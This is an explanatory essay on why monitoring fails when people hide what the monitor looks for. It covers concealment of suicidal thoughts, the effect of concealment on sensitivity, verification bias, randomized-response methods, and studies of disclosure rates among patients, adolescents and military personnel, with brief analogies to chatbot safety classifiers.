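# Monitoring that depends on the cooperation of the person being monitored

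## What does it mean for monitoring to depend on the person monitored?

Monitoring means watching a group of people to find the few who are in danger, or who are dangerous, early enough to act. A nurse asks patients whether they have thought about suicide. A social network scans posts for threats. An AI company runs a classifier (a program that scores a message, conversation or account and flags it when the score passes a threshold) over what users type to a chatbot. Some monitors work whether or not people cooperate. An airport metal detector, for example, reacts to metal in a passenger's pocket even if the passenger wants to hide it. But the nurse's question finds a suicidal patient only if the patient reveals the thought, and much of the monitoring that AI companies do is more like the nurse's question than the metal detector.

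Suicide research offers an example. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life, from passing wishes to a plan. In one study, nearly 60% of people who reported ideation in a phone app told a telephone interviewer less than a day later that they had had no such thoughts, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021).

A denial, a "no" in answer to a question, is sometimes a lie, but it can also be true at that moment or come from a patchy memory. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* (Shin, Gratch and Cha, 2025) followed 48 adolescents who had reported some ideation by app over two weeks, then asked them to look back on the same period. In an interview, 35% denied having had such thoughts, and slightly more did on an online form, so embarrassment in front of the interviewer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The adolescents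 who denied the thoughts had also had milder and less frequent ones to begin with. The word concealment is therefore best kept for the deliberate hiding of a state or intent that the person knows about. Nondisclosure is broader than denial or concealment because it includes people who were never asked, though all three can look the same to the monitor.

### From state to action

Every monitor relies on four steps: a state or intent exists, it leaves some sign, a person or program reads the sign correctly, and someone acts. A close parallel in psychology is David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, which describes how people come to judge one another's personalities. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that the person judged must give off relevant cues, the cues must be available to the observer, and the observer must detect them and then use them properly.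 Funder's model ends at the judgment, but a monitor protects people only if someone then acts on it.

The person monitored has little control over whether the state exists, though the timing of a check still matters. Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within a few hours, as Shin and colleagues point out, so a weekly question may come when they have subsided. The person has far more control over the sign, and can withhold it by saying nothing or by answering "no". The sign may also be easy to misread, as when it takes the form of a euphemism, a joke or a pretext (a false or misleading purpose given for a request).

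The last step, responding to a flagged risk, can also depend on the person's cooperation. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) describes a 30-day study in which participants rated their suicidal thoughts on a phone three times a day. If someone rated active ideation at three or more out of five, the researchers tried to reach them within 12 hours. Thirty-three people completed at least one of these check-ins. Another 21 were contacted but never completed one. Fifteen of them responded without going through with it, and six never replied. The monitor had correctly read these 21 people's reports, but under the study's rules the researchers took no further steps. How often this happens depends on the form of escalation, which means passing a flagged case to a reviewer, relative, crisis service or the police. A phone call fails if nobody answers,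 while a police visit can still go ahead.

### What the person has to go along with

Monitors differ in the kind of cooperation they need. The most obvious kind is an honest answer, and a single false one can defeat a monitor that depends on it. Examples include suicide questionnaires, websites that ask for a date of birth, and chatbots that help or refuse based only on the user's stated profession.

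Other monitoring systems analyze what people write for their own purposes, without asking them questions. These systems don't depend on honest answers, but they do depend on people writing plainly, because a classifier can score only the text it is given. Disguising one's meaning takes more effort than lying, particularly over a long conversation. It can also defeat the user's purpose, since anyone who wants useful help has to describe the problem to some extent.

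Even someone who answers honestly and speaks plainly can't be monitored after leaving the monitored channel. For researchers who use phone apps to track suicidal thoughts, this results in missing data. *Smartphone based text obtained via passive sensing* lists reduced response rates during crises among the method's weaknesses, which means that data are most likely to be missing on the days that matter most. A chatbot user can likewise close the window and take the conversation to a friend, a search engine or another company's model.

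Monitoring that relies on a person's history also depends on that person keeping one identity. Bans and records of worrying messages over several months are attached to an account, so a new account has neither unless the operator can link it to the old one. Some protections cover only people who opt in, such as parental controls that a family has to switch on, an emergency contact whom a user has to nominate, or a research study that a patient has to join. The statistics also leave out people who never opt in, so a success rate among enrolled users may describe an unusually cooperative group.

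Real systems tend to combine these requirements. For example, a chatbot might check messages for distress, track a user between sessions and offer to alert a chosen contact. For all three to work, the user must describe their distress plainly, keep using the same account and opt in to the alerts. If 80% of at-risk users met each condition, and the conditions were independent, the full system would cover about 51% of them.

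### Hiding out of fear and hiding in order to do harm

Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what will happen if they disclose them. In an interview with Psychiatric News, the psychologist Joseph Obegi lists fears of shame, stigma, hospital and seeming to overreact for attention. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, 48 of the 81 participants who recalled having suicidal thoughts while filling in the app admitted afterwards that they had understated or hidden them at least once. The researchers asked everyone who had considered doing so why. Between 70% and 80% did not want the researchers to contact them, at least half feared a welfare check by emergency services, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation.

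Many of these people were not refusing help itself; someone who conceals out of fear may accept help but object to its form. When Knorr and Ammerman asked what would have made honesty more comfortable, some participants proposed a shorter check-in or a text message instead of a call, and a few said that knowing the team would check in had made it easier to report. But more than half of those who gave a usable answer said they would be fully comfortable only without certain safety procedures, such as the check-ins, the welfare checks or the hospital.

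Other people hide their plans because disclosing them would get them stopped. Reassurance about confidentiality is unlikely to sway someone who is planning an attack or wants a chatbot's help with a fraud. Gentler handling may encourage fearful people to disclose, but for people with harmful plans it mostly makes getting caught less serious. Harsher handling may deter some people with harmful plans, but also make fearful people hide more. An operator with both kinds of user has to choose a policy without knowing who is hiding out of fear and who is hiding a harmful plan.

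The same person may cooperate with monitoring at one time and evade it at another. Someone set on suicide may hide the plan so that nobody can interrupt it, but on another night may badly want someone to interrupt.

### What concealment costs, in numbers

Four quantities describe how well a monitor performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag, so a specificity of 95% means a false-positive rate of 5%. The base rate is how common the state or intent is in the group. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. It falls as the base rate falls, because there are then more non-cases to be wrongly flagged for each true case.

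A test's sensitivity depends on who is tested, though people often quote it as a fixed property of the test. Medical researchers recognized this some time ago. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes how the same test performs differently in different groups of patients, with sensitivity typically lower where the disease is less common. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a paper on diagnosing a stomach infection, reports that sensitivity also varies with severity. If mild and severe cases should have separate sensitivities, then so, surely, should cases that people are open about and cases that they hide.

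Let c be the concealment rate, the share of people with the state or intent who hide it from a given monitor. Let s be the monitor's sensitivity for open cases and h its sensitivity for hidden ones. Open cases make up 1 − c of the total and the monitor catches a share s of them. Hidden cases make up c, and it catches a share h. Adding the two gives:

overall sensitivity = (1 − c) × s + c × h

In an invented example, a service has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are at risk, a base rate of 1%. Half of those 1,000 conceal it. The monitor catches 90% of the open cases and 5% of the hidden ones, and it wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 users who are not at risk. It therefore finds 475 people at risk (450 open cases and 25 hidden ones) and raises 4,950 false alarms, so about 9% of its flags are correct.

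| Scenario | Cases found, of 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| As described (c = 50%, s = 90%, h = 5%) | 475 | 9% |
| Better detection of open cases (s = 99%) | 520 | 10% |
| Half as much concealment (c = 25%) | 688 | 12% |
| Better detection of hidden cases (h = 50%) | 700 | 12% |
| No concealment (c = 0) | 900 | 15% |

Raising s from 90% to 99% would be a considerable engineering feat, removing nine tenths of the monitor's errors on open cases, but it would gain only 45 people. Even an s of 100% would bring the total to just 525. Halving concealment would gain more than 200 people without any improvement to the classifier. Because h is set at 5%, the same as the false-positive rate, a person who hides is exactly as likely to be flagged as a harmless user, and the monitor catches concealers only by chance.

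Concealment also makes a missing flag less reassuring. In the example, 525 of the 94,575 users without a flag are at risk, or about one in 180. Without concealment, it would be about one in 940. The rate among all users before monitoring was one in 100.

Concealment only partly explains the low positive predictive value. Even if every at-risk user were fully candid, 85% of the flags would still be wrong because the base rate is so low. If the base rate were 10%, with half of the cases still hidden, about half of the flags would be right.

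These are counts of flags, and a person who is flagged may not get help. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, 21 of the 54 people contacted never completed a check-in. At that rate, about 290 of the 475 would end up talking to anyone. This is only a rough estimate, because that study had its own rules and willing volunteers.

The formula leaves out some important differences. It treats people as either open or hidden, but many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants reported their thoughts and gave too low a number. It treats c as a constant, but the concealment rate depends partly on the monitor. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) models people who withhold whatever a particular classifier would count against them, so a new classifier changes what goes missing. The formula also weights all cases equally, which overstates the loss if the people who hide are mostly the milder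 cases. The evidence on this conflicts. Among Shin and colleagues' adolescents, 10% of those who later denied their thoughts on the form had ever attempted suicide, compared with 46% of those who acknowledged them. But *Detecting suicidal thoughts* (Gratch, Choo and colleagues, 2021), a study of 51 adults with major depression, found that deniers were no less likely than the others to have a history of suicidal behaviour. Both samples are small, and they differ in age and severity of illness, so it would be unwise to assume that people who hide their thoughts are at lower risk.

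### Why a monitor looks better on known cases

If a monitor finds 475 of 1,000 cases, its operator would probably believe that it finds about 900. Suppose the operator investigates every flag and confirms the 475 true cases. The operator later hears about the 50 open cases that the monitor missed, because those people were not hiding and the problem came out in some other way, but never hears about the 475 people who hid successfully. The operator then knows of 525 cases, of which the monitor caught 475, so the monitor's sensitivity appears to be about 90%.

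Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test result influences who gets the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with an imaging test for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Seventy-five of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients in each group were representative, there were about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The scan's sensitivity was then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

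Begg and Greenes published that scaling-up correction in 1983, and the gap it corrects can be as large in real studies as in textbook examples. In a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 55.6% after adjustment by a different statistical method. Researchers have often missed the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

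The positive predictive value in the heart study was 23.7% both before and after adjustment for the bias. It did not change because, when the test result alone decides who gets checked, the checked positives are a fair sample of all positives. An operator that reviews its flags can therefore learn how often they are right, but almost nothing about how many people it misses.

To apply the correction, a company would have to examine a random sample of unflagged users, which presents two obstacles. The first is that missed cases are rare, so the estimate depends on a handful of people. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

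The other obstacle is worse and is specific to concealment. A biopsy finds a tumour whatever the patient says, but the definitive examination for suicidal thoughts or harmful intent is usually another conversation, and a person who hid from the monitor can hide from the interviewer too. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged users would contain five or six people at risk. If concealers also hid from the interviewer, the interviews would find only about one case in every two such samples, and the corrected estimate would be the same inflated 90%. Knorr and Ammerman faced a version of this problem because they learned about concealment by asking about it in a later survey, where they acknowledge that some participants may also have kept quiet.

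Building a test set from known examples canintroduce the same distortion. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which recruit known patients and known non-patients separately tend to end up with people whose condition is unusually clear-cut. For a text classifier, the clear-cut cases are messages in which someone explicitly stated what the classifier is meant to detect.

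Overcoming this dependence requires evidence other than the person's own account. Suicide researchers start with deaths and hospital records, then check what the person last said when asked about suicidal thoughts. Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, reviewed such studies and found that about half of those who died had denied suicidal thoughts in the preceding week or month. These records cover only cases that ended in an attempt or a death, and a chatbot company would have to match them to its user accounts to use them.

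## How often do suicidal people deny it when asked?

Researchers use four main methods to estimate how often people deny suicidal thoughts. Published figures disagree partly because the methods cover different groups of people and measure slightly different things.

One way to estimate this is to start from deaths and work backwards through medical records. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman studied 157 patients who died by suicide, comparing those who had denied suicidal ideation when a clinician last asked with those who had acknowledged it. These patients were certainly in danger, but records cover only people who saw a clinician, and only the questions the clinician asked and wrote down. They also can't show whether a patient's "no" was true when they gave it.

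People who survive a suicide attempt can sometimes say whether an earlier denial was true. In interviews, some patients who had attempted suicide after reporting no thoughts of self-harm said they had none when the clinic screened them, while others said they had feared what would happen if they said yes. But survivors may differ from people who die, and they are reconstructing an earlier state of mind after a crisis.

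Researchers can also ask the same person about suicidal thoughts in two ways, usually through a phone app several times a day and then in an interview about the same period. These studies include many people who will never attempt suicide, but they can't count anyone who hides the thoughts from the app as well.

The last approach, indirect questioning, gives up on finding out who is suicidal and estimates only how many people are.

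### Counting a group without exposing its members

The statistician Stanley Warner devised the original version of randomized response. In *Randomized Response* (1965), he argued that people would have less reason to evade a sensitive question if chance hid the meaning of their answer. For example, each respondent might spin a spinner where the interviewer can't see it. The spinner has a 70% chance of landing on "Have you had suicidal thoughts this month?" and a 30% chance of landing on "Have you had no suicidal thoughts this month?" The respondent answers yes or no without revealing which question came up.

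Let π be the true share of people with suicidal thoughts. They say yes when they get the first question, and everyone else says yes when they get the second, so:

share saying yes = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

If 34% say yes, then π, the share of people with suicidal thoughts, is (0.34 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 10%. Among 1,000 people, 70 of the 100 with suicidal thoughts and 270 of the 900 without them would say yes, for a total of 340.

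Only 70 of those 340, or 21%, have suicidal thoughts. That protects the respondents but makes the method useless for deciding whom to help. The method can still estimate how often people conceal suicidal thoughts. If only 5% of a similar group said yes to a direct question, the comparison would suggest that about half of those with suicidal thoughts were hiding them.

With 1,000 respondents, the added noise widens the margin of error around that 10% to about seven percentage points either way, compared with two if everyone answered a direct question honestly. Matching the precision of the direct question would take about 16 times as many people.

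The method also depends on cooperation, since respondents have to follow the spinner. If one in ten ignored it and said no to be safe, the share saying yes would fall to 30.6% and the estimate to 1.5%. If one in ten misunderstood the instructions and answered at random, the estimate would rise to 14%. A higher estimate is therefore not always more accurate, although researchers often assume it is.

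Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Controlling social desirability bias* cites a meta-analysis that found randomised response more valid than direct questions, but also studies in which it produced equal, lower or even negative estimates. (In the example above, the estimate turns negative if fewer than 30% say yes.) In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) compared what participants in an online survey of 6,505 people said about cheating in dice games with whether they had cheated. Two variants of randomised response did no better than direct questions at reducing false answers.

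A newer design, the crosswise model, needs no spinner. It pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as having a birthday in certain months, and the respondent says only whether the two have the same answer. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth*, tried it on 1,946 students with a question about a sensitive driving behaviour. Telling students to fake a good impression badly distorted the answers to the direct question but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. Results about driving habits and dice games may not carry over to suicidal thoughts, and the main figures on suicide come from the other approaches.

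### How many people tell anyone?

The largest body of evidence is about nondisclosure, which includes people who were never asked. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis by the psychologist David Hallford and colleagues, combined 94 studies of people who had had suicidal thoughts, made plans or attempted suicide. An estimated 45.9% of the 1,044,629 participants had told another person.

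That average has a fairly narrow confidence interval, from 41.9% to 49.9%, but the individual results vary widely. The prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 12.3% to 81.8%. Almost all of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. When Hallford's team removed outliers, the average barely moved, at 45.6%, and the prediction interval narrowed to between 35.8% and 55.7%, but only 33 of the 94 studies remained. The wide interval is the better guide to what a particular clinic or company might find, because the results look consistent only after removing almost two thirds of the studies.

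Disclosure was less common among people who had died by suicide than in community samples, and less common when people reported it verbally than when they wrote online. It was more common among women, in groups with more psychiatric disorders, and when studies covered longer periods. The length of the period matters to anyone trying to spot current danger, because someone who has had suicidal thoughts for ten years has had many more chances to mention them. In *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, an article for general readers, Hallford puts disclosure of suicidal thoughts or behaviour within the past month at 38%.

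The lower figure for people who died may be an undercount. Hallford reports no documented evidence that close to 60% of them told anyone, but a remark to a friend may never reach a researcher. In an earlier meta-analysis, *The communication of suicidal intentions*, Pompili, Murri and colleagues combined 36 studies of 14,601 suicides and found that 44.5% of the people had communicated their intent. They thought this was probably too low because of how the studies defined communication. Studies that counted only spoken communication found lower rates, and better-conducted studies found higher ones.

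People who tell someone they are suicidal may also not tell whoever is monitoring them. In Hallford's data, disclosure to relatives appeared more common than disclosure to friends or professionals, although the study could not compare these rates directly. Some of the 45.9% who had told someone would therefore still be unknown to a doctor, and presumably to a chatbot.

### How many deny it in answer to a question?

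The main source is Obegi's review of 22 papers published between 2000 and 2021. About half of people with suicidal ideation denied it in interviews, and about half of those who died by suicide had denied it. Among people who attempted suicide, about 30% had denied ideation in the previous week or month. Obegi did not pool the studies statistically, so these figures are approximate and have no margin of error. They contradict the idea that people almost always hide suicidal thoughts before acting on them. The 30% figure suggests that most people who answered a question about suicidal thoughts shortly before an attempt did not deny them.

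The app-and-telephone figure of nearly 60% from Psychiatric News probably comes from Gratch and colleagues' study of depressed adults. Participants answered questions in a phone app six times a day for a week. When an interviewer then asked about the same week, 58% of those who had reported suicidal ideation in the app denied having had any. These denials were not necessarily lies, because participants had up to 42 chances to report a thought in the app and only one to remember it afterwards.

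Studies of adolescents have found somewhat lower rates of denial. Shin and colleagues describe one in which all 30 participants, who had recently received acute psychiatric care, reported suicidal thoughts by app, but only 57% did so in a later telephone interview. In another, 70.6% of adolescents recently discharged from hospital reported such thoughts in a daily diary over a month, but only 45.2% did so when looking back at the end of the month.

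Shin and colleagues' own study of 48 adolescents, published in November 2025, is among the newest, and its details suggest that deliberate concealment is a minor part of the explanation. Participants rated four statements, such as "life is not worth living for me", from one to seven, and even a single rating of two during the fortnight counted as suicidal thinking. Those who later denied any such thoughts on the online form had reported them on about five occasions on average, compared with about 21 for those who acknowledged them. Half of those who denied them had also told the researchers at the start that they had never had suicidal thoughts.

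Of the 73 adolescents who completed both the form and the interview, 65 gave the same answer both times. In a confidential exit survey, every participant who responded described their answers as accurate. Shin and colleagues conclude that evasion was probably not the main reason for the denials.

That conclusion applies to people who were candid at least once. The adolescents knew that a worrying rating might lead a psychologist to contact them and possibly tell a parent. Anyone determined to keep suicidal thoughts secret had good reason to enter a one every time, and would then have been counted as having no ideation. App studies can therefore overstate how often people lie in the interview and still miss the people who hide their thoughts most thoroughly.

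### How well does the answer predict suicide?

Other studies test whether expressing suicidal ideation predicts later suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 of these studies, covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Here the true cases are the people who later died by suicide, and the people flagged are those who expressed suicidal ideation when assessed.

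| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |
| Current and former psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Other settings, such as primary care | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

The predictive values come from the 29 studies that followed people over time, for an average of 9.1 years. Fewer than 2% of people who expressed suicidal ideation died by suicide during that time.

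Suicidal ideation was less than half as sensitive a test for later suicide outside psychiatric settings as within them. McHugh and colleagues had expected it to be a better test outside psychiatry, where fewer other risk factors would complicate the results. In groups where more people expressed suicidal thoughts, sensitivity was higher and specificity was lower. This is partly arithmetic, because when more people answer yes, they will include more of those who later die by suicide and more of those who don't. Structured questionnaires did not clearly predict suicide better than clinicians' ordinary assessments.

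As in Hallford's analysis, results varied widely between studies. Sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97%, and half of the studies fell between 25% and 67%. An organisation that planned its screening around the 41% average could be very wrong about its own patients.

### Did most people who died lie about it?

Experts often summarise this evidence by saying that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts beforehand. *Predicting suicide attempts among soldiers who deny suicidal ideation*, by Bernecker, Zuromski and colleagues, looks for other warning signs in such soldiers and opens with a version of the claim that also covers attempts. *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide*, Cambridge University Press' press release for McHugh and colleagues' paper, states more strongly that a majority of people who die by suicide deny having these thoughts when doctors ask in the weeks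 and months before death.

The paper supports only the weaker claim that about 60% of those who died had not expressed suicidal ideation at some earlier assessment. Not expressing ideation isn't always denying it, and most of the studies were unclear about how they had established it. Some studies were of patients in hospital or recently discharged, but in those that followed people forward, years could pass between the assessment and the death. McHugh and colleagues think that many of those who had expressed no ideation probably developed it later, closer to death.

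Even when most suicides occur among people who said no, that alone doesn't show that they lied. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 people in ordinary primary care will die by suicide in the following years. With the sensitivity and specificity in the bottom row of the table, about 4,000 people express suicidal thoughts, and 11 of them later die by suicide. The other 39 deaths are among the 96,000 who expressed none. The people who said yes were at several times the risk of the rest, yet almost 80% of the deaths were among people who said no, and those people could all have answered truthfully.

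McHugh and colleagues' pooled sensitivity of 41% is consistent with very different rates of denial. Suppose a clinician asked everyone who later died by suicide whether they had suicidal thoughts. The sensitivity would then be the share who had such thoughts at the time, multiplied by the share of those people who admitted them. If all of them had the thoughts, 59% hid or forgot them. If half of people with such thoughts deny them, as Obegi's review suggests, 82% had them. If only 41% had them, everyone who did admitted it.

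Studies that survey people repeatedly help explain how someone in serious danger could honestly answer "no." *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith et al., 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Over 42 days, they completed 20,255 short surveys, some hours apart and some in bursts ten minutes apart. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Zero was the most common answer for 56% of participants when they rated their current desire to kill themselves, and for 74% when they rated their intent. If a doctor had asked them about either at a random moment, "not at all" would often have been a truthful answer.

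The bursts also showed how much a slower schedule misses. The researchers would have estimated from the widely spaced surveys alone that a period of severe suicidal desire lasts 9.5 hours, but their estimate from the surveys sent every ten minutes was 1.4 hours. Thirty-one participants reported at least one moment that met the study's definition of high risk, and six of them did so only during a burst. But participants completed only 39% of the surveys on average, so the data may not include some of the worst moments.

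Other studies also find that suicidal thoughts fluctuate, though they disagree somewhat about how much. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies that tracked suicidal thoughts electronically. In one of them, a study of people who had recently attempted suicide, about a third of ratings shifted by at least a standard deviation within four to eight hours. People with higher average levels of ideation also fluctuated more, so a single check may be least reliable for those who most need it. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* (2026) found that 42% of the variation in ideation came from changes within the same person and 58% from stable differences between people. Only 2% of measurements met the study's middle threshold for an extreme shift, so a "no" from someone whose ratings had been high that morning would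 still be surprising.

Because suicidal thoughts fluctuate, someone who had them on Tuesday may truthfully answer "no" on Friday to "Are you thinking about suicide now?" They would answer "no" to "Have you thought about it in the past two weeks?" only if they had forgotten the thoughts, didn't consider them suicidal, or were concealing them. Shin and colleagues' results suggest that the first two explanations are common when the thoughts are mild and infrequent. They are less convincing for someone who has been making plans for days.

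Obegi's figure for people who died is stronger evidence of concealment than McHugh and colleagues' figure, because the denials came within a week or a month of the death. Some of those people may still have answered truthfully, since a suicidal crisis can develop quickly. Others were surely hiding suicidal thoughts, as some attempt survivors say in interviews that they did. Many participants in Knorr and Ammerman's app study also admitted to understating or hiding their thoughts. No available figure shows how many of the denials were lies.

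More frequent questions about the present moment can catch suicidal thoughts that come and go or that people would later forget, as the ten-minute surveys did. Concealment calls for a different remedy, because asking more often helps much less when a person has decided to hide the thoughts and can give the same false answer every time.

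## Why do people conceal, and what makes them more candid?

People hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians much more often in some countries than in others. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had had suicidal thoughts at some point. The share who said they had ever denied or concealed these thoughts from a doctor or clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

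Differences in honesty probably explain only part of that gap. People who have never talked to a clinician about their mental health have had no chance to deny anything, so a figure may be low because patients trust their doctors or because doctors seldom ask. The question also covered a whole lifetime, so one evasive answer 20 years ago counted as much as a habit of hiding. When Peterkin's team sorted people's reasons into categories, the largest was "negative internal experiences" (35.6%), which presumably covers feelings such as shame. Only 2% were unsure why they had hidden the thoughts.

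### What people say about their own denials

For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed 26 adults who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no thoughts of self-harm on a routine depression questionnaire. They had identified 42 such patients by searching the records of Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system.

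Many of the 26 said they had not been suicidal when they answered. The questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, but some patients had answered for how they felt at that visit. One had suicidal thoughts in general, but not in the doctor's office. Others had not planned the attempt. Ten people had been drinking at the time of their attempt, and several described an unplanned attempt after heavy drinking. Reassurance can't lead someone to disclose a crisis that hasn't started, and Richards and colleagues suggest also screening for heavy drinking.

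A few patients had been in distress but did not recognise that the question applied to them. One man who had attempted suicide said he never spent days feeling suicidal, because he acted as soon as the feeling came. He would have said yes if asked whether he felt emotionally overwhelmed. Another didn't always mention his suicidal thoughts because they tended to pass, as they had for most of his life.

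Other patients had knowingly hidden their thoughts, often because they feared the response. One man imagined handcuffs and sirens, and did not know whether his therapist would call his wife. Another patient expected people to panic, push for hospital admission and take away privileges, as they had before. A woman who drank heavily thought staff would blame the alcohol and do nothing. Another woman wanted her clinicians to feel that they and the medication were helping, even if they weren't. A promise of confidentiality would not have addressed either woman's reason for hiding her thoughts.

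Richards and colleagues don't report how many people gave each of these reasons, and there is reason for some caution about the patients' accounts. "I wasn't suicidal then" is also the least awkward answer to give a researcher afterwards, and the interviewer offered it as one of four possible explanations. Sixteen of the 42 patients refused or could not be reached, and they may have included the most guarded.

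The best source on how common each reason is is *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had both had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 191 (39%) had not told the professional about the thoughts. The paper gives their reasons as percentages of all 513 participants, which makes each reason look rarer than it was. The table instead gives percentages of the 191 non-disclosers, who could choose more than one reason.

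| Reason for not telling the professional | Number | Share of the 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that it would not stay confidential | 133 | 70% |
| Other mental health problems interfered more with life | 81 | 42% |
| The thoughts would pass, or were a phase | 80 | 42% |
| Expected judgement or a poor response | 74 | 39% |
| The thoughts had become a normal part of life | 74 | 39% |
| A professional could not do anything about them | 65 | 34% |
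| The professional had never asked | 61 | 32% |
| A previous disclosure had gone badly | 25 | 13% |

Fear of exposure is the most common reason, but several other common reasons have little to do with fear. Someone who regards the thoughts as background noise, or who is waiting for the professional to raise the subject, isn't trying to hide anything. Of the 191, 111 had told somebody else, so they were keeping the thoughts from the professional in particular.

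Those who had not told the professional had milder ideation on average, scoring 10.4 on a 50-point scale against 13.9 for those who had. This supports the view that people who stay silent tend to be less severe cases, but 54 of the 191 had still attempted suicide at some point. The sample was 84% female, had a median age of 17 and was recruited through Facebook advertisements. Worry about confidentiality may be stronger at that age, when many people live with their parents. Some participants may have had the thoughts only when they were not seeing a professional, since the survey asked about both over the whole year.

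### When an answer can cost a career

American soldiers fill in a health form shortly before they return from a deployment, and their answers go on their medical record. Colonel Christopher Warner, an Army doctor (not the Warner who devised randomised response), suspected that many soldiers were not answering honestly. *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, in Psychiatric News, describes how his team tested this in a brigade about to leave Iraq. The team invited 2,500 soldiers to complete an anonymous survey as well as the routine form, and 1,712 did. Both contained the same questions on depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal ideation.

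| What soldiers reported | Routine form | Anonymous survey | Share missing from the routine form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% | 65% |
| Suicidal ideation | 1.2% | 4.7% | 74% |
| Worry about conflict with family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 37% |

The last column gives the estimated concealment rate if everyone was truthful when anonymous. If some soldiers hid their thoughts on both forms, the real rates are higher. The gap is narrowest for family conflict, which is probably the least damaging of the three to admit to an employer.

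Volunteers for the anonymous survey might have been more troubled than the rest of the brigade, but that can't account for the whole difference. Even if none of the 788 soldiers who declined had suicidal thoughts, the rate among all 2,500 would be 3.2%, more than twice the rate on the routine form.

The soldiers worried about their careers, what superiors and comrades would think, and the quality of the care on offer. Many also believed that reporting a problem would delay their return home. Elspeth Cameron Ritchie, a former Army psychiatrist, says this was never official Army policy. Still, soldiers who believed it had as much reason to hide a problem as if it had been. Yet only about a fifth of those who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering the routine form honestly. Asking people whether they feel able to be honest may miss much of the concealment.

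A British study found a weaker and less consistent effect. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) gave questionnaires to 611 military personnel in Iraq. Every other copy was anonymous, while the rest asked for name, date of birth, service number and address. This is close to a randomised experiment, and the two groups were similar in most respects. Probable PTSD appeared in 4.8% of the anonymous group and 1.7% of the identifiable group. Rates of common mental disorders, such as anxiety and depression, were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

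Neither result is precise. The PTSD finding rests on 15 people in one group and five in the other. The plausible effects on common mental disorders range from a slight decrease to a doubling of the odds, so the study can't rule out a substantial effect. Fear's team found the contrast puzzling and suggested that personnel might see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness. Some of their other results fit that idea. In the anonymous group, 46.6% agreed that they would be seen as weak if they had a mental health problem, compared with 34.2% in the identifiable group, but the share who thought it would affect their career was about 41% in both.

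The American and British studies also tested different things. Warner's team compared an anonymous survey with an official form that could lead to a referral and a permanent record. Fear's team compared two research questionnaires and promised everyone that commanders would not see the answers and nobody would be referred for care. The British figures therefore isolate the effect of giving a name when doing so is supposed to have few consequences. The American figures also include the effect of a possible referral and permanent record, which may be why the gap was larger.

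Both studies compare groups and can't identify which individuals hid something. In *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, Nevin (2009) could do so by comparing the forms that 11,179 US service members completed before deploying to Afghanistan with their medical records. The form asks whether they have sought counselling or care for their mental health in the past year. Of the 465 who had received a mental health diagnosis in that time, only 224 (48.2%) answered yes.

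The question was about a recent event, so changes in mood don't explain the missing answers as they might explain a denial of suicidal thoughts. But the other 241 people may not all have been hiding something. The diagnoses included attention-deficit disorders, and for roughly one in seven of the people diagnosed, the disorder was never the main diagnosis at an outpatient visit. Someone who mentioned low mood while seeing a doctor about back pain might honestly not think of that as seeking mental health care.

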